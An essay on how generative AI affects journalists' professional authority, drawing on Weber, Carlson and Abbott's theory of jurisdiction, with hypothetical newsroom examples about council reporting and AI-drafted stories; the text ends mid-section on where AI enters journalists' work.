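# Generative AI and the professional authority of journalists

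## Journalism's claim to be believed, and the argument that AI unsettles it

Journalistic authority is the recognised right of journalists to have their accounts of events accepted as true and worth attention. It matters because readers cannot check most of the news they read. Suppose a report says that a chemical plant two hundred miles away leaked overnight and that the company had known for months about a faulty valve. The reader did not see the leak, has never met the engineer quoted in the report and cannot see the company's maintenance records. A second report might help, unless its reporter relied on the same engineer. The reader therefore decides whether to believe the account largely on the basis of who produced it. The media scholar Matt Carlson, in *Journalistic Authority* (2017), starts from this situation and asks why anyone accepts a news story's version of events.

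Some scholars now argue that generative AI unsettles journalists' claim to be believed. Generative AI is software, mainly large language models, that produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt. Anyone can use it to produce a plausible account of a leak in seconds, whether or not the leak happened. How this affects journalists depends on what their authority rested on before.

### What journalists offer in place of proof

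Part of the answer is skill. *Reinforce, readjust, reclaim* (Møller, Skovsgaard and de Vreese, 2025) describes how journalists have long claimed a distinct expertise in gathering and verifying information, deciding what matters most and getting it to the public. In the case of the leak, that means finding the engineer, confirming that he worked at the plant, obtaining the maintenance log and putting the allegation to the company. Readers see almost none of this work, only a finished story with some traces of it, such as a named source or the company's reply.

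Journalists claim an odd sort of expertise, which the journalism scholars Anderson and Schudson (2019), in *Objectivity, Professionalism, and Truth Seeking*, call both grandiose and modest. Journalists say they can identify and interpret the parts of social reality that matter most to the public, yet most of them also describe themselves as generalists who ask questions. A heart surgeon claims knowledge that a patient could not pick up in a month of reading, whereas American reporters' claim, on Anderson and Schudson's account, has more to do with their willingness to put sources' voices above their own views.

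That attitude is a norm, and shared norms are another reason journalists give for being believed. If readers know that reporters in general must keep to the evidence and admit its limits, they have some reason to believe a reporter they have never heard of. In the United States this norm is called objectivity, but it varies between countries. Anderson and Schudson cite a survey, already old when they wrote, of journalists in Germany, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Nearly all the Americans said that their political views had no relation to those of their employers, while Italian and German journalists on national newspapers said that the two were close. Northern European journalists can count as fully professional, with distinct standards and a commitment to public service, and still take sides, so their readers may rely on a newspaper while knowing its politics.

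Journalists also draw authority from the way news looks and sounds. Moon (2018), reviewing Carlson's book, lists professional conduct, the accepted forms of a news text, and the stories that journalists tell about their own work, including prizes such as the Pulitzer. Readers have learned to see a report that opens with the main fact, attributes each claim and quotes the other side as the work of someone who knows the job.

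A journalist's employer also supports the claim to be believed. Journalists are, in Anderson and Schudson's phrase, "almost always hired hands", and the organisation that hires them publishes their work under its name. Its editors can question a story before publication, it can publish a correction afterwards, and people it defames can sue it. A reader who knows nothing about the reporter may know a good deal about the newspaper, including how it handled its last mistake. None of this obliges anyone to believe the story, and Moon describes the authority of journalists as nonbinding. A reader can disregard a report they think is mistaken, whereas the losing party in a court case must obey the judgment even if it thinks the court was wrong.

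### An occupation without a licence

Doctors and lawyers can also show a licence. In most countries, journalists have no licence and need no degree. Governments help doctors and lawyers control who enters their fields, but Anderson and Schudson point out that journalists have no such control. There is no international standard either. In *Defining Journalism*, a paper for the Council of Europe, Banisar (2023) found no formal qualifications or educational criteria for becoming a journalist, and a general consensus among human rights bodies that mandatory licensing violates freedom of expression.

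In a 1985 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected Costa Rica's argument that requiring journalists to belong to a professional association, the *colegio*, was simply the normal way to organise a profession. The American Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information, which is what journalists do, but it does not guarantee the practice of medicine as such. Licensing journalists therefore keeps people from the full use of a right in a way that licensing surgeons does not. Defenders of the Costa Rican rule also argued that it would secure truthful and objective news. The court thought it contradictory to restrict expression in order to guarantee it, and warned that such a system could become a source of great abuse. It accepted, however, that journalists need a code of ethics with penalties for breaking it.

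The UN Human Rights Committee reached the same position in 2011, in General Comment 34. It described journalism as a function that full-time reporters share with bloggers and others who publish their own work, and found general state licensing of journalists incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. States may run limited accreditation schemes only where journalists need privileged access to a place or an event.

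In practice, governments differ on whether journalists need a licence. *Registering Reporters* (Strasser, 2010) looked at roughly 100 countries and found that about a quarter required some kind of licence. Strasser used a broad definition that covered both Yemen and Chile. Yemen issued a full licence, open only to Yemeni nationals aged at least 21 with a qualification or three years' experience. Chile let anyone do the work but reserved the title of journalist, and the legal protection of confidential sources that came with it, for graduates of recognised journalism schools. Some governments are still tightening their rules. *Ministry tightens press registration and regulations* (International IDEA, 2025) reports that Cambodia's press accreditation for 2026 requires a letter of good conduct from the local authorities and excludes applicants who face legal action or a formal complaint. Officials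 there increasingly refuse to speak to reporters without accreditation, so a press card functions much like a licence.

Where journalists are not licensed, readers cannot look up a reporter in a register, and no board can strike off a bad one. Journalists still have some legal recognition. Anderson and Schudson mention privileged access to political leaders and the American shield laws, which protect confidential sources. But the law does not restrict who can do the work. When a commuter photographed the aftermath of the London Underground bombings in 2005, news organisations around the world printed the pictures without having to ask whether the photographer was qualified. People are equally free to publish news with the help of a language model.

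### From filled-in templates to generated text

Software was writing news well before ChatGPT. The programs newsrooms adopted in the 2010s worked from templates. A person wrote sentences with gaps in them and rules for choosing which sentences to use, and the program filled the gaps from a table of figures. For a football match, a rule might select "thrashed" for a win by four goals or more and "edged past" for a win by one. Møller and colleagues explain that newsrooms used the method mainly in fields such as sport and finance, to turn match scores and company results into text, because it needs structured data. *The Washington Post* ran a Twitter bot that reported scores and medal counts during the 2016 Olympics. A few years later *The Guardian*'s Australian edition published a story on political donations, charts included, that its in-house system ReporterMate had produced.

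In a system of this kind, a person has written every phrase in advance. Any error in a story must therefore come from the figures or a rule, and someone can find and fix it. Journalists mostly took the arrival of such software calmly. Research that Møller and colleagues review found that they did not see it as serious competition, because it handled routine work and left them the tasks they considered their real expertise. Many welcomed it for the time it would free.

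Large language models, by contrast, learn statistical patterns from a vast body of text and generate an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before, with no sentences drafted beforehand. The user can supply a transcript, a thirty-page report or a one-line request instead of a table, and the output can take the form of a match report, an obituary or an investigation. But a model can also produce a fluent statement that is false, and an editor who finds the error has no underlying rule to correct.

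Researchers disagree about how sharp a break this is. Møller and colleagues treat OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the start of a fundamentally different threat, because the models go beyond routine tasks to finding story ideas and constructing narratives. *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of Dutch newsrooms, stresses continuity. It traces the technology back through automatic transcription in the late 1990s and even treats the Olympics bot as an early demonstration of generative AI. The study has a point about newsrooms, which had been automating for decades, but it overstates the continuity in the software. The Olympics bot could report a medal count because someone had prepared it to do so. It could not have written about a leaking chemical plant unless someone had also prepared a template for leaks and a table of leak data.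 A language model needs neither, which matters for journalists' authority because much of what they write does not begin as a table.

The models have also become more capable since much of the scholarship was published. Møller and colleagues, in an article first published in 2024, argued that many models could not give facts about current events because their training data was old, and that the models could neither carry out complex news analysis nor come up with new ideas. That account is now out of date. By late 2026 the leading models still make factual mistakes, but they search the web as they work, read large collections of documents, analyse data and write up what they find. They can also run as agents, carrying out a long series of steps with little supervision.

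### The argument in four premises

Together, these developments support an argument about the authority of journalists that Dodds and colleagues make, in substance, in their study. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Journalists' authority has rested on their expertise and on the backing of news organisations.
2. Generative AI lets outsiders, and machines with little human help, produce what used to look like the product of that expertise.
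3. Public scepticism weakens the backing that news organisations can give.
4. Authority lasts only while other people accept it.

Therefore, journalists must continually renegotiate their authority.

The premise about expertise and backing is an empirical claim about why audiences in the past believed the news when they did, and it could be false or incomplete. Readers in a town with one newspaper may have believed it because they had nothing to compare it with. Others may have believed a paper because it shared their politics. Testing the premise would require evidence about audiences, beyond what journalists say about themselves.

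The premise about AI is also empirical, and it contains two claims. One is about what the software can produce, which tests can establish. The other is about what readers used to take as a sign of expertise. The words "look like" matter because the premise does not require a machine to have gathered or verified anything. An invented report of the chemical leak, with quotations from an engineer who does not exist, has the same form as a true one. When writing in that form took training and several hours, the form was weak evidence that somebody had done the work behind it. Once it takes almost no time or skill, readers can infer much less from it. The web had already made publishing cheap, and Moon notes that digital technology lowered the barriers to entry for people without the traditional training. Generative AI also reduces the time and skill needed to write.

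Surveys can show whether people have become more sceptical of news organisations, and in which countries. Other evidence is needed to show whether that scepticism makes an organisation's name less valuable to its reporters, since people may tell a pollster that they distrust the media and still rely on a particular newspaper. Dodds and colleagues attribute the loss of trust to misinformation and to the unverified accounts that compete with journalism on digital platforms. The premise about scepticism therefore does not depend on AI.

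The premise that authority depends on acceptance comes from Carlson, who treats authority as a quality of the relationship between those who claim it and those who assent to it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott's idea of jurisdiction, an occupation's accepted control over a kind of work, depends on recognition in a similar way. No survey could refute the premise, because it defines the word "authority". A critic can still object that this definition leaves out trustworthiness. A careful reporter whom nobody believes has no authority in this sense but still deserves belief, and a journalist can also have authority without deserving belief.

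The conclusion draws on both kinds of premise. If authority always depends on acceptance, journalists had to keep winning acceptance in 1950 too, and the need for renegotiation is not new. The empirical premises add that the old means of winning acceptance now work less well. Even then, "continually" is justified only if the pressures keep changing, so that no new settlement lasts for long. Saying that journalists must "renegotiate" their authority, rather than that they will lose it, also presupposes that they still have something to offer and that audiences are still listening. Dodds and colleagues themselves credit the idea of constant renegotiation to research on digital news from 2007 and 2008, when the newcomers were bloggers.

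## Authority: a relationship between journalists and those who accept their accounts

Suppose a town council votes to close the public swimming pool, and the local newspaper reports the vote. A resident who was not at the meeting reads the report and starts looking for another pool. She accepts the account because the newspaper published it, without weighing any evidence, and she would think it odd if a neighbour asked her to prove it. The newspaper has authority with her on events of this kind.

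Authority is easy to confuse with power and persuasion, which often accompany it. Power doesn't require anyone's recognition. If the council threatens to withdraw its advertising and the editor drops the story, the council has power over the editor, even if the editor thinks the threat is disgraceful. Persuasion depends on the merits of a case. A campaigner who takes the resident through the pool's accounts may convince her that closure is a mistake, but a stranger with the same figures would have convinced her just as well.

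Expertise is an ability, and a person can have it without having authority. A retired accountant may read council budgets better than anyone at the newspaper, but he has no authority if nobody asks him. Credibility is the believability of a particular message or speaker. A phone video of the vote can be credible even though the teenager who posted it has no authority on next month's meeting. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone who could let you down. The resident may trust her sister without treating her as the authority on what the council did. A man who distrusts the newspaper's owners may still cite its report to end an argument.

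People often grant someone authority because they trust them or see them as an expert. But trust, perceived expertise and authority can each change without the others, so evidence that trust or perceived expertise has fallen does not show that authority has.

### Weber's three types

Sociologists who write about authority usually start with Max Weber. Dodds and colleagues say that, in theories stemming from Weber, professional authority combines expertise, social legitimacy and institutional norms. Legitimacy is central to Weber's own account, but he did not treat expertise as a separate ground of authority.

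Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He wanted a narrower concept for stable rule, so he defined *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Authority is the legitimate exercise of that control. In Weber's sense, people obey when they act on a command because it is a command, whatever they think of its merits, as when a clerk follows a filing manual they think is stupid.

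Weber then sorted legitimate authority by the grounds on which it claims obedience:

- **Legal authority** rests on a belief in properly made rules. People obey an official only within the limits of the office, so a planning officer can refuse an extension but cannot tell the applicant how to vote.
- **Traditional authority** rests on a belief that long-standing customs are sacred. People owe personal loyalty to whoever holds the position that custom has established, such as a hereditary chief.
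- **Charismatic authority** rests on devotion to an individual whom followers regard as exceptional, such as a prophet or a war hero. It is likely to disappear if the leader keeps failing.

Weber called these pure types and expected real cases to mix them. A newspaper has traces of all three. An editor's authority over a reporter is legal, since the editor's job includes the right to reject a story. Readers may defer to a newspaper because it has covered the town since 1870, or to a war correspondent because of her courage. But none of this explains why the resident believes a routine report about a swimming pool, since the reporter has given her no order to obey. Weber also expressly excluded influence that comes merely from being better at something, giving skill in discussion as one example.

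Experts in general are hard to place in this scheme. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, in his introduction to the 1947 English edition of Weber's book, argued that Weber had merged the authority of the office-holder with that of the professional. Weber thought technical competence made bureaucracies efficient, and he described bureaucratic administration as control by means of knowledge. But an official's right to give orders comes from the office. Parsons gave the example of a company treasurer, who can sign cheques for large sums without being any better at it than the bank clerk who cashes them.

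A doctor in private practice holds no office in this sense and cannot force anyone to take a pill. Patients follow "doctor's orders" because they believe the doctor has knowledge they lack and will use it for their benefit. Parsons thought Weber probably neglected this kind of authority because he overemphasised coercion. The expertise-based account therefore comes more from Parsons's criticism of Weber than from Weber's own work.

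Journalists resemble Parsons's doctor more than Weber's official, though not closely. A doctor's degree and licence show that she is qualified before a patient has formed any impression of her, but most reporters have no licence. Patients also find out, at least sometimes, whether the treatment worked, while a reader of foreign news may never learn whether a report was right.

### Carlson's relational theory

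Weber treated legitimacy as the probability that people will hold certain attitudes and act on them, which places authority partly in the minds of those who accept it. Carlson applies a similar idea to journalism, an occupation that gives no orders. He argues that authority exists in a relationship, so it is not a thing journalists can possess or lose.

The relationship is unequal. Kosterich (2019), reviewing Carlson's *Journalistic Authority*, explains that journalists have access to events and audiences depend on that access. For example, residents who miss a council meeting rely on the reporter who attended. Software that writes fluent news stories does not by itself change this, because it does not give anyone access to events.

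Carlson describes three practices through which journalists make their work legitimate. The first is to claim a professional identity built on autonomy, objectivity and expertise. The reporter claims to owe the council no favours, to keep her opinion of the pool out of the story and to understand the budget. The second is to use recognised news forms. The setting in which a story appears also helps readers interpret it. On a front page, the pool report sits among other stories that an editor judged important. In a social media feed, it may appear between gossip and an advertisement designed to look like news, and the newspaper no longer controls how the setting affects its meaning. The third is to tell stories about journalists themselves. When a newspaper celebrates the reporter who uncovered a fraud by sitting through years of committee meetings, it also explains why readers should want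 a reporter at those meetings.

Whether these practices succeed depends on four outside influences: audiences, sources, technologies and critics. Audiences can refuse to accept journalists' accounts. Sources and journalists give each other standing. When the reporter quotes the council's finance director, she publicly presents him as the expert on the budget, and his willingness to talk to her makes her look well informed. Moon notes that journalists often choose sources who represent mainstream opinion, so journalists' own standing may suffer when the public turns against officials.

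Technology cannot accept a journalist's account, but it changes journalists' relationships with the people who can. If the council streams its meetings, the reporter can cover them from her desk, and residents can watch them without her. Critics help define acceptable conduct for journalists. A reader who complains that the pool report left out the opposition's case is holding the newspaper to a standard that its journalists share, while someone who calls all reporters liars is not. Kosterich points out that Carlson only touches on this deeper suspicion, in which people dismiss the news altogether instead of criticising it.

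Journalists' authority consists of several relationships, so it can weaken in one and hold in another. Council officials may still return a newspaper's calls even if younger residents never read the paper. Anyone who argues that journalists are losing authority therefore has to say who has stopped granting it. General trust surveys may not identify these people, and Carlson questions how well such surveys measure trust.

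Moon criticises the book for focusing almost entirely on the United States, since some features of the relationship between journalists and audiences are probably specific to a market-driven press. Dodds and colleagues apply the book's theory in the Netherlands, where the organisations they studied included the public broadcasters NPO and NOS.

### What Anderson and Robinson argued

Dodds and colleagues say that authority is continuously renegotiated, but the older works they cite for this, a 2007 article by Sue Robinson and a 2008 chapter by C. W. Anderson, do not match the claim exactly.

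Robinson (2007), in *Institutionalization of Online News and the Creation of a Shared Journalistic Authority*, examined what 35 journalists said about how technology was changing American newspapers. She found that they were sharing the telling of the day's news with people outside the institution, and she expected this to affect the press's authority "eventually". The article is therefore evidence that journalists were giving up some control over production, but not that their authority had already changed.

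An earlier pilot study, Robinson's *Gateway or Gatekeeper*, put online in 2018, shows what this sharing looked like. It uses comments that 14 online editors and producers at ten publications made, mostly in March and April 2005. The editors insisted that their main job was to extend the newspaper's existing authority. *The New York Times* had closed many of its online message boards because of abusive posts, and it wanted news staff to write its campaign blog, with proper editing. But readers were gaining some influence over other decisions. Staff at nj.com kept a story up longer when many people clicked on it, and the executive editor of Washingtonpost.com was considering asking residents to report from places his staff could not reach.

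Robinson concluded that journalistic authority prevailed online but was now shared, as journalists, sources and audiences negotiated what the news was. She acknowledged that she had not chosen the sample rigorously. Because everyone in it produced news, the study shows how editors thought about readers but not whether readers accepted this shared authority.

Dodds and colleagues also credit Robinson with the view that journalists can strengthen their authority by showing how they work. The pilot study gives some reason to doubt this. A *Christian Science Monitor* reporter travelling with American troops in Iraq wrote a first-person blog that included photographs of himself and passages about his wife and feelings. Robinson thought the blog gave readers a friend on the inside, and that the institution lost some of the power it had as an anonymous supplier of facts. Both views could be right,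 since explaining how a reporter verified a claim is different from sharing the reporter's feelings.

According to Dodds and colleagues, Anderson's chapter ties authority to how well news organisations adopt new technology while keeping human editorial oversight. Anderson was writing when bloggers and other outsiders were attacking the idea of journalistic expertise. This challenge was more radical than the word "renegotiate" suggests, because someone who thinks reporting takes no special skill has no reason to negotiate over who counts as a journalist. After fieldwork in Philadelphia, Anderson also came to think that scholars had paid too much attention to how journalists talk about themselves, because authority also depends on their work and tools. Such talk can also mislead scholars, since a newsroom can keep talking about verification after it has stopped doing much of it.

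The idea of continuous renegotiation is closest to Carlson's account of authority, which involves continuous "repair, defense, and adaptation", a phrase Kosterich quotes.

### Three parts of editorial authority

Carlson's theory identifies who grants authority but does not break it down into parts that a researcher could check one at a time. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *FAccT-Checked*, offer such a breakdown. They reviewed 209 records from journalism studies, research on how people interact with computers, and work on the fairness and accountability of algorithms. They define editorial authority as the combination of three things:

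- **Decision rights**: the power to choose what is reported and published, including the order and framing of stories.
- **Epistemic warrant**: the grounds on which people accept a claim to know something. In journalism these include verification and the conventions of a news text.
- **Responsibility**: being the person or organisation that others can hold to account for the result.

Editorial authority in this sense is narrower than Carlson's journalistic authority, because it mainly concerns how news organisations produce the news. It also requires all three parts together, so it excludes both an owner who can order a story onto the front page but whose word readers do not take for what the council did, and a local historian whom readers believe but who cannot put anything on the front page. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that AI is moving editorial authority towards language models inside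 newsrooms and technology companies outside them. They present their framework as one defensible interpretation of the literature.

Suppose the newspaper no longer sends anyone to council meetings. Software transcribes the council's recording, and a language model drafts a 400-word report on the pool vote. The next morning an editor reads the draft, shortens the headline and publishes it.

The editor had decision rights over the draft, since she could have changed or rejected it. But the meeting lasted three hours and covered fourteen items. The model selected the pool for the draft and left out a school meals contract that the council had awarded without competition. The editor didn't know about the contract, so she never decided whether to report it. She could make that decision if she read the agenda or instructed the software to list every contract. Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska, who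 describe three scenarios with increasing use of AI, write of journalists either sharing editorial authority with opaque systems or outsourcing it. An editor who works from the agenda is sharing that authority, while one who sees only the draft has outsourced the selection of news, even though she approves every story.

Suppose an AI-generated draft reports that a council voted seven to five. A reporter in the room would have known this from watching the hands go up. If the editor plays the recording of the vote before approving the draft, the newspaper has good grounds for the figure, perhaps better than a tired reporter's notes. If she merely finds the figure plausible, her approval adds no evidence, though readers will probably still assume that someone checked.

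The newspaper remains responsible for errors in AI-generated drafts. If it wrongly reports that a councillor voted for closure, it will have to correct the story and may face a legal claim. However, the editor may struggle to explain the mistake. A reporter could have admitted to confusing two councillors with the same surname, but the editor may know only that the software got it wrong.

A newspaper that approves the draft is therefore fully responsible for it, despite having had less say over what counted as news. Its grounds for vouching for the account depend on whether the editor opened the recording, which readers cannot tell from the published page.

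### Telling erosion from reshaping

The claim that AI forces journalists to renegotiate their authority has content if it identifies which terms have changed and in whose favour. Employers and unions regularly negotiate wages, for example, and it still matters whether this year's settlement is a rise or a cut. Without such details the claim can look empty, because journalists have always had to negotiate their authority.

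A part of journalists' authority erodes when they lose it, even if someone else gains it, as when a decision passes from editors to a software supplier. A part is reshaped when journalists keep it on new grounds or exercise it through new tasks. Applying these definitions to each of the three parts gives criteria that a researcher could check.

| Part of authority | Evidence of erosion | Evidence of reshaping |
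|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Editors publish drafts unread, or approve nearly all of them, including those with serious errors or omissions | Editors decide what the software covers and what it must flag, and these choices change what appears |
| Epistemic warrant | Readers stop preferring the newspaper's account to an unsourced one, or journalists stop checking claims | Readers keep accepting reports, but for a new reason, such as a link to the recording |
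| Responsibility | Nobody corrects errors, or the newspaper refers complaints to its software supplier | An editor still answers for errors, but now for how she set up and supervised the software |

Any such test needs a realistic baseline. If the newspaper had stopped sending reporters to the council years ago and had been rewriting press releases since, a checked draft based on the full recording may be better supported by evidence than the coverage it replaced. The test also has to follow the same readers over time and separate the effects of AI from those of job cuts or political polarisation.

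More competition does not by itself show that journalists' authority has eroded either. Amigo (2025) quotes a warning that journalism risks becoming just one of many forms of communication competing for authority. That would be a loss of warrant only if people stopped giving journalists' accounts more weight than competing accounts.

If editors stop checking and readers do not notice, journalists still have authority in Carlson's sense, because readers still accept their accounts. But the warrant for that authority has weakened, because readers' reason for accepting the accounts is now false. A single conspicuous error could reveal this.

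Dodds and colleagues conclude that authority is adapting rather than eroding, as journalists become supervisors, gatekeepers and interpreters of AI-generated material. By these criteria, they are mainly claiming that decision rights are being reshaped. They base their conclusion on 13 interviews, averaging 34 minutes, with journalists, editors and managers between May and August 2023, when the newsrooms were still testing tools and revising their guidelines. The interviews are good evidence of what the participants wanted to keep control of, but they do not show how often editors rejected a draft or caught an error.

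One journalist in the study predicted that some stories would soon carry a statement that a human had typed them, meaning that the writer had checked the facts and spoken to real people. If readers believed a story because of such a statement, they would be accepting it on new grounds. Dodds and colleagues did not interview any readers.

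## Jurisdiction: an occupation's control over a kind of work

Readers can reject a newspaper's account of a council vote, but they have little say in who writes it. The council's press officer would gladly write it, a resident with a blog might publish sooner, and the newspaper's owner may want to replace three reporters with one editor and a language model. Journalists who want to keep the work have to defend it from all of these people.

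In the sociologist Andrew Abbott's terms, they are all competing for jurisdiction over the news, which includes the right to do the work and to judge it. Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) draws on the history of professions in England, France and the United States. Earlier sociologists had listed traits of a profession, such as a licence, a code of ethics and formal training, and counted how many an occupation had. Pithan and Kalsing (2019) explain in *Jurisdição profissional* that Abbott thought such lists describe an occupation's outward structure and leave out who does what, for whom and how. Any group can also write its own code of ethics. Abbott started from the work and asked how one group comes to control it.

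### How occupations win and lose work

In Abbott's theory, occupations compete for tasks, meaning human problems that an expert can help with. Examples include a toothache, a disputed will and a wish to know what the council decided. Tasks are limited, so one occupation's gain is often another's loss. Psychotherapists, for example, took over much of the clergy's work with people in personal difficulty, which Abbott describes as a surrender. Contests tend to begin when something disturbs the existing arrangement, such as a new technology, a change in the law or a surplus of trained people looking for work.

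An occupation can claim control over a kind of work in three arenas. In law, it may seek an exclusive right to the work. Before the public, it tries to show that its members are the right people to ask. In the workplace, its members do the work or direct those who do. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, follows one contest through all three. In the 1980s, accountants began expanding worldwide into other professional services, including legal services sold by firms in which lawyers and accountants practised together. They made the most progress in countries where the legal profession was fragmented. In the United States, a professional rule stopped lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers. A commission of the American Bar Association recommended relaxing the rule in 2000, but the association's delegates rejected the recommendation. Enron and other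 scandals then damaged accountants' public credibility, and the state bars' debate over the rule tapered off.

Formal claims can also have little effect on daily work. Between 1937 and 1944 the American Bar Association reached national agreements with debt collectors, accountants and other groups whose work overlapped with lawyers'. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (Abbott, 1986) gives these treaties little attention because they had little to do with what happened in the workplace. A newsroom policy that puts journalists in charge of AI could have the same weakness.

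Journalists have always had a weak legal claim to their work, since most countries let anyone do it. The EU's AI Act gives them some help by attaching legal value to editing. It requires publishers to disclose that AI generated certain texts on matters of public interest, but *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) notes an exemption for text that has undergone human review or editorial control and for which a person holds editorial responsibility. The exemption does not depend on occupation, however, so a campaign group that edits its own output and takes responsibility for it could presumably use it too.

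### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divides expert work into three stages, with names borrowed from medicine. Diagnosis is gathering information about the client's problem and classifying it. Inference is reasoning from the problem to a suitable response, and it matters most when the link between them is unclear. Treatment is the response itself. A doctor who sees a patient with a cough may diagnose an infection, work out that the usual drug would react badly with the patient's heart medicine, and prescribe another.

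An occupation cannot keep exclusive control over a routine link between diagnosis and treatment, because outsiders can learn it. If every cough called for the same syrup, nobody would need a doctor to treat one. Abstract knowledge, meaning general principles that apply to new cases, gives better protection. It also helps an occupation to expand. Doctors who understand how infections spread can claim a say over a city's drains as well as its patients. But Abbott thought there was an optimum level of abstraction, and it is hard to convince people of the value of principles too general to solve their problems.

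Few contests over jurisdiction end with one occupation in full control. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) uses Abbott's theory to compare how far doctors had let nurses prescribe drugs. It lists five limited settlements that can result instead. The newsroom examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Settlement | Who controls the work | Newsroom example |
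|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One occupation controls all of it | Journalists choose, write and check every report |
| Subordination | One occupation gives orders to another | An editor directs the technicians who run a drafting system |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One occupation controls the knowledge but lets others practise | Editors write the rules for match reports, and club volunteers apply them |
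| Division of labour | Two occupations control separate parts as equals | Journalists produce the stories, and engineers run the personalised front page |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One occupation may interpret or modify what another does | Engineers control the front page, and editors may ask for changes |
| Client differentiation | Different groups serve different clients | Specialist reporters serve subscribers, and production staff with AI tools serve everyone else |

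"Nurse prescribing" covers several of these settlements. Some nurses assess the patient and choose the drug themselves, while others prescribe only after a doctor's diagnosis or supply a named drug under a written protocol. "Using AI in the newsroom" is just as vague, and counting AI-assisted stories would not make it more precise. In *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016) criticize Abbott's concept for lacking testable parameters, but they also show that simple counts are a poor substitute. Sweden and Germany had almost the same number of nurses per doctor (2.9 and 3.0), but Swedish nurses had much more autonomy.

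Kroezen and colleagues found that countries seemed to give nurses wider prescribing rights when their main aim was efficiency. If newsrooms follow the same pattern, journalists will give up more control when managers adopt AI to save money than when they adopt it to improve coverage. Nobody has shown that newsrooms follow this pattern, but researchers could test it.

### Why Abbott called journalism permeable

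Abbott discussed journalism at some length as one of several occupations that deal in information. According to Anderson and Schudson, he thought American journalists had claimed jurisdiction over the collection and distribution of current, qualitative information about general events. The word "qualitative" distinguishes their work from that of accountants and statisticians, but not from advertising, which paid for the news.

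Abbott called journalism a "permeable occupation". People move freely between journalism, public relations and other kinds of writing, and nobody can exclude a person who has no journalism degree, belongs to no association or rejects the code of ethics. Abbott was more interested in how competition had shaped journalism than in whether this permeability disqualified it as a profession.

Anderson (2014), in *The Sociology of the Professions and the Problem of Journalism Education*, describes law as having a solid core, made up of the law degree and admission to the bar, and a thin border zone where lawyers deal with paralegals, accountants and expert witnesses. Journalism, he suggests, is almost entirely border zone. Its schools share no central body of knowledge, and many take pride in teaching a craft learned by reporting in the field. Reporters may know a great deal, but Anderson and Schudson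 call their knowledge "real and expert but by no means abstract". By Abbott's theory, that lack of abstraction leaves their control over their work poorly protected.

### Public relations and blogging

Journalists have nevertheless kept hold of the news through earlier contests, and two of these show different ways of doing it.

In the 1920s, material written by public relations agents was filling American newspapers. The agents could write in the style of a news story, and some had been reporters. Journalists responded by stressing things like objectivity, balance and news analysis, which agents working for a client could not easily offer. Abbott calls this kind of response division, because one occupation separates itself from another. Public relations remained a rival, and *The public relations profession as discursive boundary-work* describes it as having struggled with neighbouring fields,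 including journalism, for more than a century.

Competition from public relations is only one explanation of why American journalists took up objectivity. Anderson and Schudson list others, including new technology, the commercial interests of newspapers and the weakening of political parties during the Progressive Era. Weaker parties could explain why reporters valued independence even without competition from public relations. The episode therefore supports only the claim that journalists under pressure from imitators changed what they said was distinctive about their work, and that the change lasted.

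Newspapers dealt with bloggers in another way, by copying them. When the internet made publishing cheap, outsiders began to report and comment on the news without an employer, and news organisations added blogs and other online practices to their own staff's work. Abbott calls this amalgamation, in which the dominant occupation tries to neutralise a threat by absorbing it. Møller and colleagues point out that, as a result, employers began to expect journalists to handle everything from research to production and distribution, and that traditional skills in investigation and newsgathering became less important.

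Newspapers adopted the blog format more successfully than they met the challenge from bloggers. Singer's *Contested Autonomy* (2007) argues that bloggers contested journalists' right to define and police their own norms of truth and openness. Hiring a blogger does not stop other bloggers from criticising a newspaper's reporting. PressThink's *Why “Bloggers vs. Journalists” is Still With Us* traces the continuing quarrel to psychology, with each side treating the other as its ideal opponent.

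Neither precedent fits generative AI perfectly. Division worked against press agents because, unlike reporters, they had clients to please, but a language model can draft for either. Amalgamation is easier, since any newsroom can take out a subscription. But a newspaper that adopts a model still depends on the company that makes it, whereas hiring a blogger gave the newspaper control over what the blogger wrote for it.

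### Where AI enters journalists' work

Møller and colleagues apply Abbott's theory to AI. Their argument is conceptual and draws on earlier research, with no newsroom data of their own. They argue that pressure to cut costs and newsroom technology had made news work more routine long before ChatGPT, and that routine work is the easiest to take over.

In diagnosis, journalists try to establish what the public needs to know. Doctors and lawyers meet their clients, but most reporters rarely speak to readers. Newsrooms have come to rely instead on audience metrics such as clicks and shares, which are easier for an algorithm to handle than an editor's instinct is. The clients might also be the advertisers who pay for readers' attention. Møller and colleagues think the conclusion is the same either way, because advertisers want measurable attention.

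At the inference stage, journalists decide which events to cover and how. They have turned much of their news judgment into rules of thumb that an outsider can learn. They choose sources so that both sides are quoted, and they decide whether an event is news by checking it against a familiar list of features, such as conflict or a famous name. At the treatment stage, they produce the story, usually in one of a few stable formats. The most routine kind of treatment, which critics call churnalism, is repackaging material from elsewhere without adding an original idea.

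This account is persuasive about average news output, but journalists do very different kinds of work. Three examples show how much exposure varies.

When a local football club loses 3–1 and is relegated, readers want to know the score and what it means for the club, so diagnosis takes no effort. Inference means recognizing that relegation matters more than the third goal, which a programmer could write as a rule. The match report has a standard form. Because all three stages are routine, newsrooms could automate such reports with templates.

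A court reporter has a list of the day's thirty cases, which gives only names and charges. She chooses to cover a care-home manager accused of stealing from residents, although a footballer's speeding case would attract more clicks. She has to decide whether the judge's order protecting one resident's identity also rules out naming the home, and whether the case suggests that inspectors missed something. Her report then follows a standard pattern of name, age, charge, plea and sentence. A language model could draft it from good notes, but that would help little if nobody took the notes, and a mistake about the judge's order could lead to legal action against the newspaper.

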